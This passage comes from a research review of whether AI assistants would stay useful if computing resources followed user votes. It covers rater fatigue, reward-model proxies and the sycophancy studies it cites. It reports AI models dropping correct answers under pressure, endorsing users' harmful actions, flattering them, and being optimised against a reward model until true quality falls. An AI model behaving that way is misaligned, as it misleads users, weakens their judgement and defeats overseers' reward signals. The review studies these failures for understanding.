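Use of new AI models can rise quickly without falling afterwards. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps and developers can use hundreds of models. Use of each new model jumped and then stabilised within a few weeks, though use of Gemini 2.5 Pro continued to grow more slowly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from its predecessor, while the two Gemini models did not obviously take share from rivals. However, all three models were prominent and the data covered only three months, so other models may have faded faster.

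Total use of a model can stay steady even as many individual users come and go. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter data, tracked groups of people who started using a model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month. The analysis suggests they stayed because these models were the first to solve a particular problem for them. Some people left DeepSeek's models and later returned. People may leave because their curiosity fades, but they also leave because they have finished a project or found something cheaper.

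These figures describe use, not approval. The closest evidence on ratings comes from Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1.26 million blind votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. The share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. This was probably because people had become used to better AI in general, rather than bored with old models, since people who first voted in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than those who first voted in 2023.

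The relative standing of the models was steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed at about two thirds, with a margin of error of about 2 points over seven months. A large but temporary bonus for strong new models should have made that share fall. A small bonus remains possible, because the share did fall during 2023, when there were few votes, and the stronger model in a pair isn't always the newer one.

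Whether rising standards favour old assistants over new ones depends on how the centre calculates approval scores. In a side-by-side comparison, the same strict voter judges both assistants. If the centre instead averages all the stars an assistant has ever received, an old assistant keeps its ratings from more lenient times. A new one then starts at a disadvantage, and the same voters could appear to dislike novelty.

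People whose standards rise also reward improvement rather than novelty. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6% of the time) as at the beginning (19.4%).

### Separate branches and pooled scores

On Picbreeder, an unusual image could have descendants if just one person liked it. Under a pooled score, an unusual assistant that only 10% of voters prefer to its rival soon has almost no processors. An assistant that most people find refreshing can do well until they get used to it, but then it has to win on other merits or change again. People with different tastes can therefore sustain novelty when each chooses for themselves, while a pooled score may reward it only briefly.

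The evidence for this is only suggestive. No one has had the same people breed the same kind of picture both on separate branches and by a common vote. Picbreeder also differed from the music experiments by keeping every published image and letting users choose where to start, and either feature might explain much of its variety. A common vote doesn't always remove variety quickly, either. In µµµTunes, the melodies split into several clusters under one.

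There is better evidence that novelty depends on keeping some unpopular variants, since many of Picbreeder's best-rated images had parents outside the top-rated group. Picbreeder could easily keep unpopular images because storing one more took nothing away from the others. A computing centre can also store an unpopular assistant easily, but running it takes processors away from the assistants that most people prefer.

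## How tired and absent raters change the outcome

Rater fatigue is the decline in the care, consistency or number of people's judgements as they keep rating. Researchers in interactive evolution have treated it as their main obstacle since the 1990s. Picbreeder's users bred an image for about 20 generations before publishing it, which is close to the usual limit when one person does all the choosing. Under approval allocation, tired voters might judge carelessly, and those who stopped voting would leave the decision to those who continued.

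### Why one person can't choose for long

*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on systems that evolved images, music and hearing-aid settings, among other things. People normally managed at most 10 or 20 generations. Each generation was small because the candidates had to fit on one screen or, for sounds, which people hear one after another, because a person could remember only so many. Ten candidates over 20 generations make 200 judgements, whereas the formula used to try to re-evolve Picbreeder's images could score images 4.5 million times in a single run.

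Takagi was less concerned about inconsistency. In simulations based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, evolution still worked well despite the noise. It also didn't have to find a single best candidate, since users can't tell many of the good ones apart. But this is reassuring only if ratings vary randomly around a steady taste, and tiredness might push everyone's ratings in the same direction.

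A crowd can get past the 20-generation limit by sharing the work. DarwinTunes ran for over 2,500 generations with about 12 ratings per listener, and Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each. A public computing centre therefore wouldn't have to stop after 20 monthly rounds. But votes could keep coming in while their quality fell or fewer people cast them.

### What happens to judgements over time

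People who compare AI answers are inconsistent even after a rest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. That is the rate we would expect if each choice independently had about a 20% chance of going against the person's settled preference, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. Any effect of fatigue would add to this inconsistency.

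There is weak evidence of such an effect. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality, on the paper's own measure, fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators picked the better of two answers, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used the paper's new rating method. Each group had only five people, so differences between individuals could explain the gaps. The people who compared 60 pairs of stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) showed no sign of rushing as they went on. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair.

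However, raters who keep a steady pace may still judge less consistently over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention. They also worked faster over time, but the biggest speed-up came early, while agreement was still stable.

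Tiredness may not be the main reason for this decline. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, their agreement was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. Labelling was much more spread out in the later batches, perhaps because they coincided with tests and deadlines at the students' university. To separate tiredness from scheduling, researchers have to vary the working hours. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, did this with 72 people who scored spoken answers in an English exam. They compared four schedules that differed in total scoring time per day and in time spent continuously on one task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, acknowledge that direct evidence is limited on how working conditions affect people who compare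 AI answers.

The largest study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline in accuracy over time. It analysed about nine million pieces of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The workers studied had each completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, with a median of between 6 and 23 hours of work. Between the start and end of their time on the job, their average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. The image descriptions became slightly more repetitive.

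The results may differ because the students had to finish the whole set of tweets, whereas Mechanical Turk workers could take a break or leave whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues' averages exclude workers who tired quickly and left before their hundredth task. Voters in an approval scheme would also be free to stop, so fatigue might show up mainly as people leaving.

Accuracy may also be easier to keep up when the answer is visible in a picture than when a rater has to look something up. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) studied crowd workers who searched the web for evidence and judged whether statements were true. They spent considerably longer on the first statements than on the last and ran fewer searches as they went on. They may have become bored, tired or more efficient, and the figures can't show which.

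Experience can improve judgement too. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The weakest items got higher scores when they came first than when they came last, while the best item got a lower score when it came first. The workers apparently avoided extreme scores until they had seen the other items. A voter who leaves after giving a single star rating may therefore distinguish good assistants from bad ones less sharply than someone who has rated several.

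### Rating a few and estimating the rest

An operator can reduce fatigue by asking for fewer judgements. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues kept a population of 100 candidates but showed the user only nine, and the user picked the best of those. The program then scored every other candidate by how closely its genetic code matched the pick's.

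In a test of the method on strings of 100 zeros and ones, where more ones are better, a simulated user picked the best string on the screen. After 20 picks, the best string had 70 ones on average. A conventional system with ten candidates did about equally well, but it needed 200 ratings. Asking for a pick only every fifth generation gave even better results.

The researchers then added random errors to the number of ones that the simulated user saw. With a pick every fifth generation, the best strings had the following average numbers of ones:

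| Standard deviation of the errors | Nine best strings shown | Nine random strings shown |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| 1 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 60.4 | 64.8 |

The best of nine random strings would have about 57 ones, so the largest errors eliminated most of the progress. As a population improves and becomes more uniform, errors of the same size hide more of the remaining differences. Takagi's reassurance about noise therefore holds only while the noise is small compared with the differences between candidates. Showing the nine best strings made mistakes harder to correct, because after a bad pick the screen filled with similar strings.

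A computing centre could collect votes on a few assistants and estimate scores for the others from their similarity to those few. This would save voters' time, but those estimates would depend on how the centre measured similarity. If it compared writing style, an accurate assistant and an inaccurate one that wrote alike would get nearly the same score.

### Paying a crowd

In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen paid many people to do a little rating each. Mechanical Turk workers earned five cents for scoring nine images on a scale of one to five. Five workers rated each generation, and each run lasted ten generations. 726 people completed 2,300 tasks, which would have cost about $115 before fees.

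Paying raters produced real selection. When evolution started from images that a program had already chosen as unusual, the final favourites scored higher than the initial ones in a separate set of ratings. The method also improved the layout of four fixed pictures on a page, a task few people would do for fun.

Paying workers didn't solve the problem of combining different tastes. In preliminary tests, averaging the scores favoured mediocre images, because many of the interesting ones divided opinion. Lehman and Miikkulainen therefore counted only each worker's highest-rated images. The test results support the suspicion that pooling ratings helped make DarwinTunes' music bland.

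Careful judgements of AI answers would also be much more expensive. If checking an answer takes five minutes and the rater earns $15 an hour, each vote costs $1.25, or 25 times as much as a glance at nine images. Paid raters aren't affected by the answers they approve, so the operator would need a way to verify that they had checked them.

### Letting a model stand in for people

A computer model of someone's taste can make any number of judgements without tiring. Krol and McCormack tested this in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* with an artist who had written a program that makes abstract line drawings. The artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 drawings. An AI model that can interpret images then compared all 4,950 pairs in about 16 minutes.

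The artist's and the model's rankings had a correlation of 0.80, but they differed most on the best drawings. The two top fives had no drawings in common, the top tens shared about one, and the top twenties shared about nine. When the model chose which drawings to breed from, the drawings often became too dark and dense after several generations, and instructions to avoid this didn't fully solve the problem. The artist still found some of the results useful.

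A model's scores can correlate highly with human ratings mostly because it rejects obviously bad candidates, but selection depends on how it ranks the best ones. If the model overrates dense drawings, more of them become parents and the next generation contains more dense drawings. A similar drift appeared in simulated creatures bred to be "solemn". Those selected by an AI judge became hollow, while those selected by people became dense.

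The reward models used in RLHF are also stand-ins for human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues that trained a model against a reward model. The trained model's scores from the reward model kept rising after its scores from a larger model, which represented the true goal, had begun to fall. An operator who uses a stand-in would need people to keep rating some of the current winners, because checking the stand-in once, on the original candidates, wouldn't reveal this problem.

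### When users stop checking

People may also stop checking because it no longer seems worth the effort. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game between users and developers, who make either safe or unsafe AI systems. Some users adopt a system without checking it, and some never adopt one. Others check every round and stop using a system that turns out to be unsafe. More trusting users check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds.

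In the main example, each pairing lasts ten rounds. A safe system is worth 4 per round to its user, and an unsafe one does 0.8 of harm. Developers earn 4 per round of use, minus 0.5 if the system is safe or a 0.1 penalty if it is unsafe. If nobody checks, an unsafe system earns its developer 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. A user who checks abandons an unsafe system after the first round, so it earns an average of 0.39 per round over the ten rounds. If all other users adopt without checking, a safe system earns its developer more than an unsafe one as long as more than about 11% of users check.

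But once most systems are safe, checking brings no immediate benefit. Users who don't check get the same payoff of 4 without the effort, so others copy them. When too few people check, unsafe systems become profitable again.

The outcome then depends on how much checking reduces a user's payoff. In simulations where users and developers copied successful strategies, all developers kept building safe systems when the reduction was small. With a reduction of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. With a reduction of 1, a quarter of the benefit of a safe system, most users at first adopted systems without checking them. Developers then switched to unsafe systems, and users stopped using AI.

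Checking survived at higher costs when simulated users learned from their own experience and occasionally tried a strategy at random. At a cost of 1, enough of the more trusting type remained to discourage unsafe development, because their checking costs were less than half those of users who always checked. At a cost of 2, half the benefit of a safe system, checking died out and unsafe systems took over. But when users and developers tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers stayed safe even at that cost.

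Checking might die out sooner under approval allocation than in the model, where a check always reveals the truth and protects the person who makes it. Careful voting mostly benefits others, and each further check may feel harder as a voter tires. Both points are inferences, and the model's thresholds depend on illustrative numbers. One remedy in the model doesn't require vigilant users. If the penalty for an unsafe system is higher than the cost of making it safe, widespread use of safe systems is stable even when nobody checks.

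### How fatigue could change what spreads

No one has studied the whole process by which tired voters affect which assistants survive. Random errors slow selection for every trait equally, so fatigue would favour some traits over others only if it affected some judgements more than others.

Voters may plausibly rely more on visible cues as they tire, because other traits take more effort to judge. Voters often have to look something up to find out whether an answer is correct, and researchers have measured a decline in searching among crowd fact-checkers. Length, tone and formatting are visible at a glance, and they affect votes on real AI products. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people comparing AI answers reread the one they chose more than the one they rejected, perhaps to confirm their choice. None of these findings shows that the same voters rely more on visible cues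 as they tire, so this is still an inference.

Suppose, for illustration, that fresh voters give usefulness a weight of 0.6 and agreeableness 0.4, while tired voters still give agreeableness 0.4 but give usefulness only 0.1. If the two traits vary equally and independently, agreeableness spreads faster once tired voters cast more than 40% of the votes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a simple formula for a shift that many voters share. If a fraction $f$ of judgements come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of preferring one kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall chance changes from $p_0$ to

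$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47, however many people vote. Ten rounds of this under the replicator rule turn equal shares into a ratio of 3.3 to 1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain may favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no new data on it.

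Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The centre might take their agreement as strong evidence of quality when it is partly due to the conditions they worked in.

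The effect of absent voters is easier to document. In each of Hata and colleagues' three datasets, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work. Long-term workers were older and more often female than the overall workforce. In Lehman and Miikkulainen's image experiments, 419 of the 620 workers completed only one task. Researchers have measured how unevenly people take part, but not whether the most active voters on AI systems want different things from everyone else.

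Users who vote more often could reverse the result if their preferences differ from those of other users. Suppose 100 enthusiasts vote ten times a month and 900 other users vote once. Assistant A is preferred by 80% of the enthusiasts but only 40% of the others. It gets 1,160 of the 1,900 votes, or 61%, although only 44% of users prefer it. Suppose also that A and its rival start with equal shares of the processors, and that each month the centre multiplies each assistant's share by its votes and rescales the shares to total 100%. After six months, A has more than 90% of the processors.

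The average quality of judgements can also improve when raters drop out. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied how accurate the work had to be to count as acceptable. A stricter standard didn't make people more careful, but the less accurate workers tended to leave. A public vote on AI assistants would usually have no such standard, so careless voters would have no particular reason to leave, while careful ones would still have to put more effort into each vote.

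## Whether people rate flattering AI answers higher

Someone asks an AI assistant to analyse John Donne's poem "Song", believing that Sylvia Plath wrote it. The assistant may discuss the poem as Plath's even though it can name the right author when asked directly. Approval allocation will favour assistants that go along with such mistakes if users rate that answer above a correction, and will work against this sycophancy if they rate it lower.

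### Factual, opinion and social sycophancy

Factual sycophancy means abandoning or leaving out a correct answer because the user seems to believe something else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one test, they challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%. The Donne example comes from a third test, in which the researchers credited 15 famous poems to the wrong poets.

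Opinion sycophancy means siding with the user on questions that have no settled answer. In the usual test, which Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022, the assistant reads a description of a user's background and beliefs and then says which of two positions it supports. A score of 50% means the assistant sides with users as often as against them. A higher score shows that its answers depend on who is asking, but doesn't show that any particular answer is wrong.

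Social sycophancy means approving of what users have done or how they see themselves. It can occur even when an assistant contradicts the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it as the share of answers that approved of the user's action, among those that explicitly approved or disapproved. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models also approved of 47% of potentially harmful actions in another set, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

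When rating answers, voters are more likely to catch factual sycophancy than social sycophancy, at least if they check. They can look up who wrote a poem, but not whether a user was right to skip a friend's wedding.

### The first evidence from raters

Later papers usually cite Sharma and colleagues for the claim that raters reward sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer workers chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance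 of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points when the others stayed the same.

Under the replicator rule, a 56 to 44 advantage would still turn equal shares into a ratio of 11 to 1 after ten rounds. But an assistant can gain from agreeing only when users reveal what they believe. If they do so in a fifth of their prompts, the overall preference is 51.2 to 48.8, and the ratio after ten rounds is only 1.6 to 1.

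Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts about 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction that explained the error, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Developers may therefore be able to make corrections much more popular by having their assistants explain them.

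Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up. The result therefore shows how well outsiders can recognise a persuasive falsehood, not how people react when an assistant contradicts them.

Optimising answers for the reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a false attribution. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, false attributions became more common, and feedback on users' work depended more on whether the users said they liked it.

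### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied people who had more of a stake in the answer. In two of their experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum, without knowing the forum's verdict. They then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the model was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

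The table shows how much the approving answer changed people's responses, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

| Response | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" author (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
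| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to put things right or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

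In the live chats, the approving model's average quality rating was about 9% higher. Suppose a computing centre multiplied each assistant's share of the processors by its average rating in every round. If everyone came for this kind of advice, an approving assistant that started with half of the processors would have 70% after ten rounds. Participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, before they could find out how the advice affected the relationship.

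People who were told that an AI had written the answer trusted it less and rated it lower than people who thought a human had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict about as much. A warm style made no significant difference to quality ratings.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they did not test whether people prefer approval to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took neutral answers as approval. All the participants lived in the United States. The live chats were about deliberately ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who was in the wrong, so some of the approval may have been deserved.

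### Comparison with an ordinary assistant

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary baseline with no special instructions, one that put accuracy before agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic and one that was strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

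In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. In another, 198 people got feedback from one on two emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

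Cheng and colleagues' approving model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. So in both sets of experiments, people rated an AI model with roughly the usual amount of agreement higher than a more critical one. Neither set shows that an assistant would get higher ratings by flattering people more than today's products do. Ratings might therefore do more to keep sycophancy at its present level than to increase it.

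Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small advantage for extra flattery. People may also have rated the accurate version lower because of its manner rather than its accuracy, although it was instructed to stay respectful. If so, developers could recover some of the lost approval by making it more tactful. The final quality of the emails did not differ significantly between the versions, so the accurate version did not clearly give users better results.

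### Flattery that people notice

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies in their sample explicitly measured human perception. The studies used methods such as invented user profiles, repeated questioning, misleading keywords or images, and AI judges. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling what these tests measure "agreeableness bias" unless people have confirmed that the answers seem sycophantic. Counting how often an assistant abandons its answers can show that it is unreliable, but not how users would rate it.

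In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) report three studies in which a total of 877 participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and then rated the chatbot. Their answers separated sycophancy into three parts. Excitement about the conversation was associated with favourable views of the chatbot, while obsequiousness, which included excessive flattery and eagerness to please, was associated with unfavourable views. Uncritical agreement had mixed associations. These findings are correlational. The participants were also reading someone else's conversation, so they may have noticed flattery more readily than the person being flattered would have.

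Some users notice when an AI flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which ChatGPT users complain of stock praise such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". Some users tested ChatGPT with writing whose quality they already knew, and others compared its answers with books, search results or other AI models. People who post about flattery are probably more alert to it than most. But Rehani and colleagues also note that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

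Obvious flattery may also reduce trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) sets out two opposing hypotheses about an assistant that moves towards the user's opinion: it may feel less threatening, or it may seem inauthentic. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 50 people did a task with standard ChatGPT and 50 with a version designed to be sycophantic, and the researchers measured their trust before and after. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite this experiment and three other works in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) for the view that systems that rarely challenge mistakes feel less trustworthy.

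People can also fail to notice that an AI is flattering them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had used the disapproving model. Stanford (2026) suggests that this was partly because AI models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about having pretended for two years to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model answered that these "unconventional" actions seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

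If voters penalise gushing praise but not this quieter approval, they would favour assistants that flatter in a neutral tone. Surveys might then show fewer complaints about flattery even though the assistants contradicted users no more often than before. No one has tested this over several rounds of selection.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. They considered prompts that reveal a user's false belief, which the model can endorse or correct. In an idealised version of RLHF, the shares of the two kinds of answer follow the replicator rule, with multipliers that rise exponentially with reward. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average multiplier than corrections, which means they are overrepresented among highly rewarded answers. If the model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing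 answers have 1.5 times the average multiplier of corrections, agreement rises to 39%. With the same multipliers, a model that agrees 1% of the time rises only to 1.5%. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that almost always gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

With strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers largely determine both averages. A few very high-scoring agreeing answers can then make agreement more common, even if most agreeing answers score below most corrections. When a reward model learns from votes, agreeing answers can also win most of the votes but receive a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose agreeing answers win 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten but lose 99 to 1 in the tenth. They win more than half of all votes, but the average log-odds favour corrections, and so does a well-fitted Bradley-Terry reward.

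To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the AI's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

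Correction was therefore rewarded on most prompts, but a model could still learn to agree where raters or reward models are easiest to mislead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. They note that this requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and that a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

They also conjecture that raters favour agreement more strongly when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. This could matter a lot if resources were allocated by approval, since users would normally rate answers to their own questions. If the conjecture is right, Sharma and colleagues' misconception test would understate the preference for agreement, because its raters did not write the prompts.

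### How strongly real votes favour agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether raters favored sycophancy or just agreement with users who were right. The researchers used an AI grader to assess whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied it to three collections of human choices, including the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used.

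| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preferred answer was usually no more agreeable than the rejected one, and the gap between the two was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This weakens the argument that people simply vote for flattery, but a model trained on such votes might still learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

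The gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters rate answers to their own prompts, so this is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. But the collections also differ in raters, instructions and topics, any of which could explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues found a clear preference for approval in the same area, personal conflicts.

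A public computing centre might therefore get quite different results depending on how it recruits and instructs its voters. People asked to consider a range of values could favour answers that agree with them much less than casual voters do, even if both groups saw the same assistants.

### Where sycophancy begins

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three families of small open models at successive stages of training. The base models had learned only to predict text. Supervised training then taught them to imitate example answers, and preference training followed, using RLHF or a similar method. Two of the families then went through a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

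The factual test measured how often models abandoned correct answers under pressure. The opinion test came from Perez and colleagues. The social score combined measures of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's assumptions.

| Kind of sycophancy | Model family | Base | After supervised training | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
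| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

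After supervised training, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after supervised training was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion test. It came from the training stage with checkable answers, which uses no human ratings.

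The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, where 50% is neutral. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after supervised training and 42 points above it after preference training, so it had 83% of its final bias towards the user before preference training. Supervised training still accounts for most of the increase from the base model.

Human preferences may also have shaped the supervised examples, since many came from other AI models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy was stronger on average for preferred answers than for rejected ones in all three families. But each family was trained on between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the supervised data included the individual datasets with the strongest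 pattern.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of models from five lineages and found that base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did so to some extent. This seems to conflict with the high factual scores of Yang and colleagues' base models, but the tests differ, and base models often produce garbled replies that are hard to score. Yao and colleagues conclude that giving in to an objection and being swayed by a claim in the prompt have different origins.

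Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of agreement that don't require votes. One is the instructions given to an AI judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained copies of a small model with judges that rewarded these values, and compared them with copies trained to the opposite standard. The instructions for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained to the opposite standard. Values chosen at random increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

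Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, a short profile of the user placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore be more sycophantic in daily use than it appears on a voting site, where it has no information about them.

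### Why votes could still spread it

Approval allocation can spread a trait that ratings did not create. Suppose assistants A and B learned different amounts of agreement from their supervised examples, so that A endorses 30% of users' false claims and B endorses 50%. With equal shares of the processors, the average is 40%. If voters prefer B by 52 to 48 in each round, B has 69% of the processors after ten rounds and the average rises to 44%, even though neither developer has changed anything and no one has trained a model on the votes.

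New models could then pick up the habit without preference training. If developers use B's answers as supervised examples because B is popular, researchers running a test like the one by Yang and colleagues would attribute the resulting sycophancy to the supervised stage. They would have to trace where the examples came from to discover the influence of votes.

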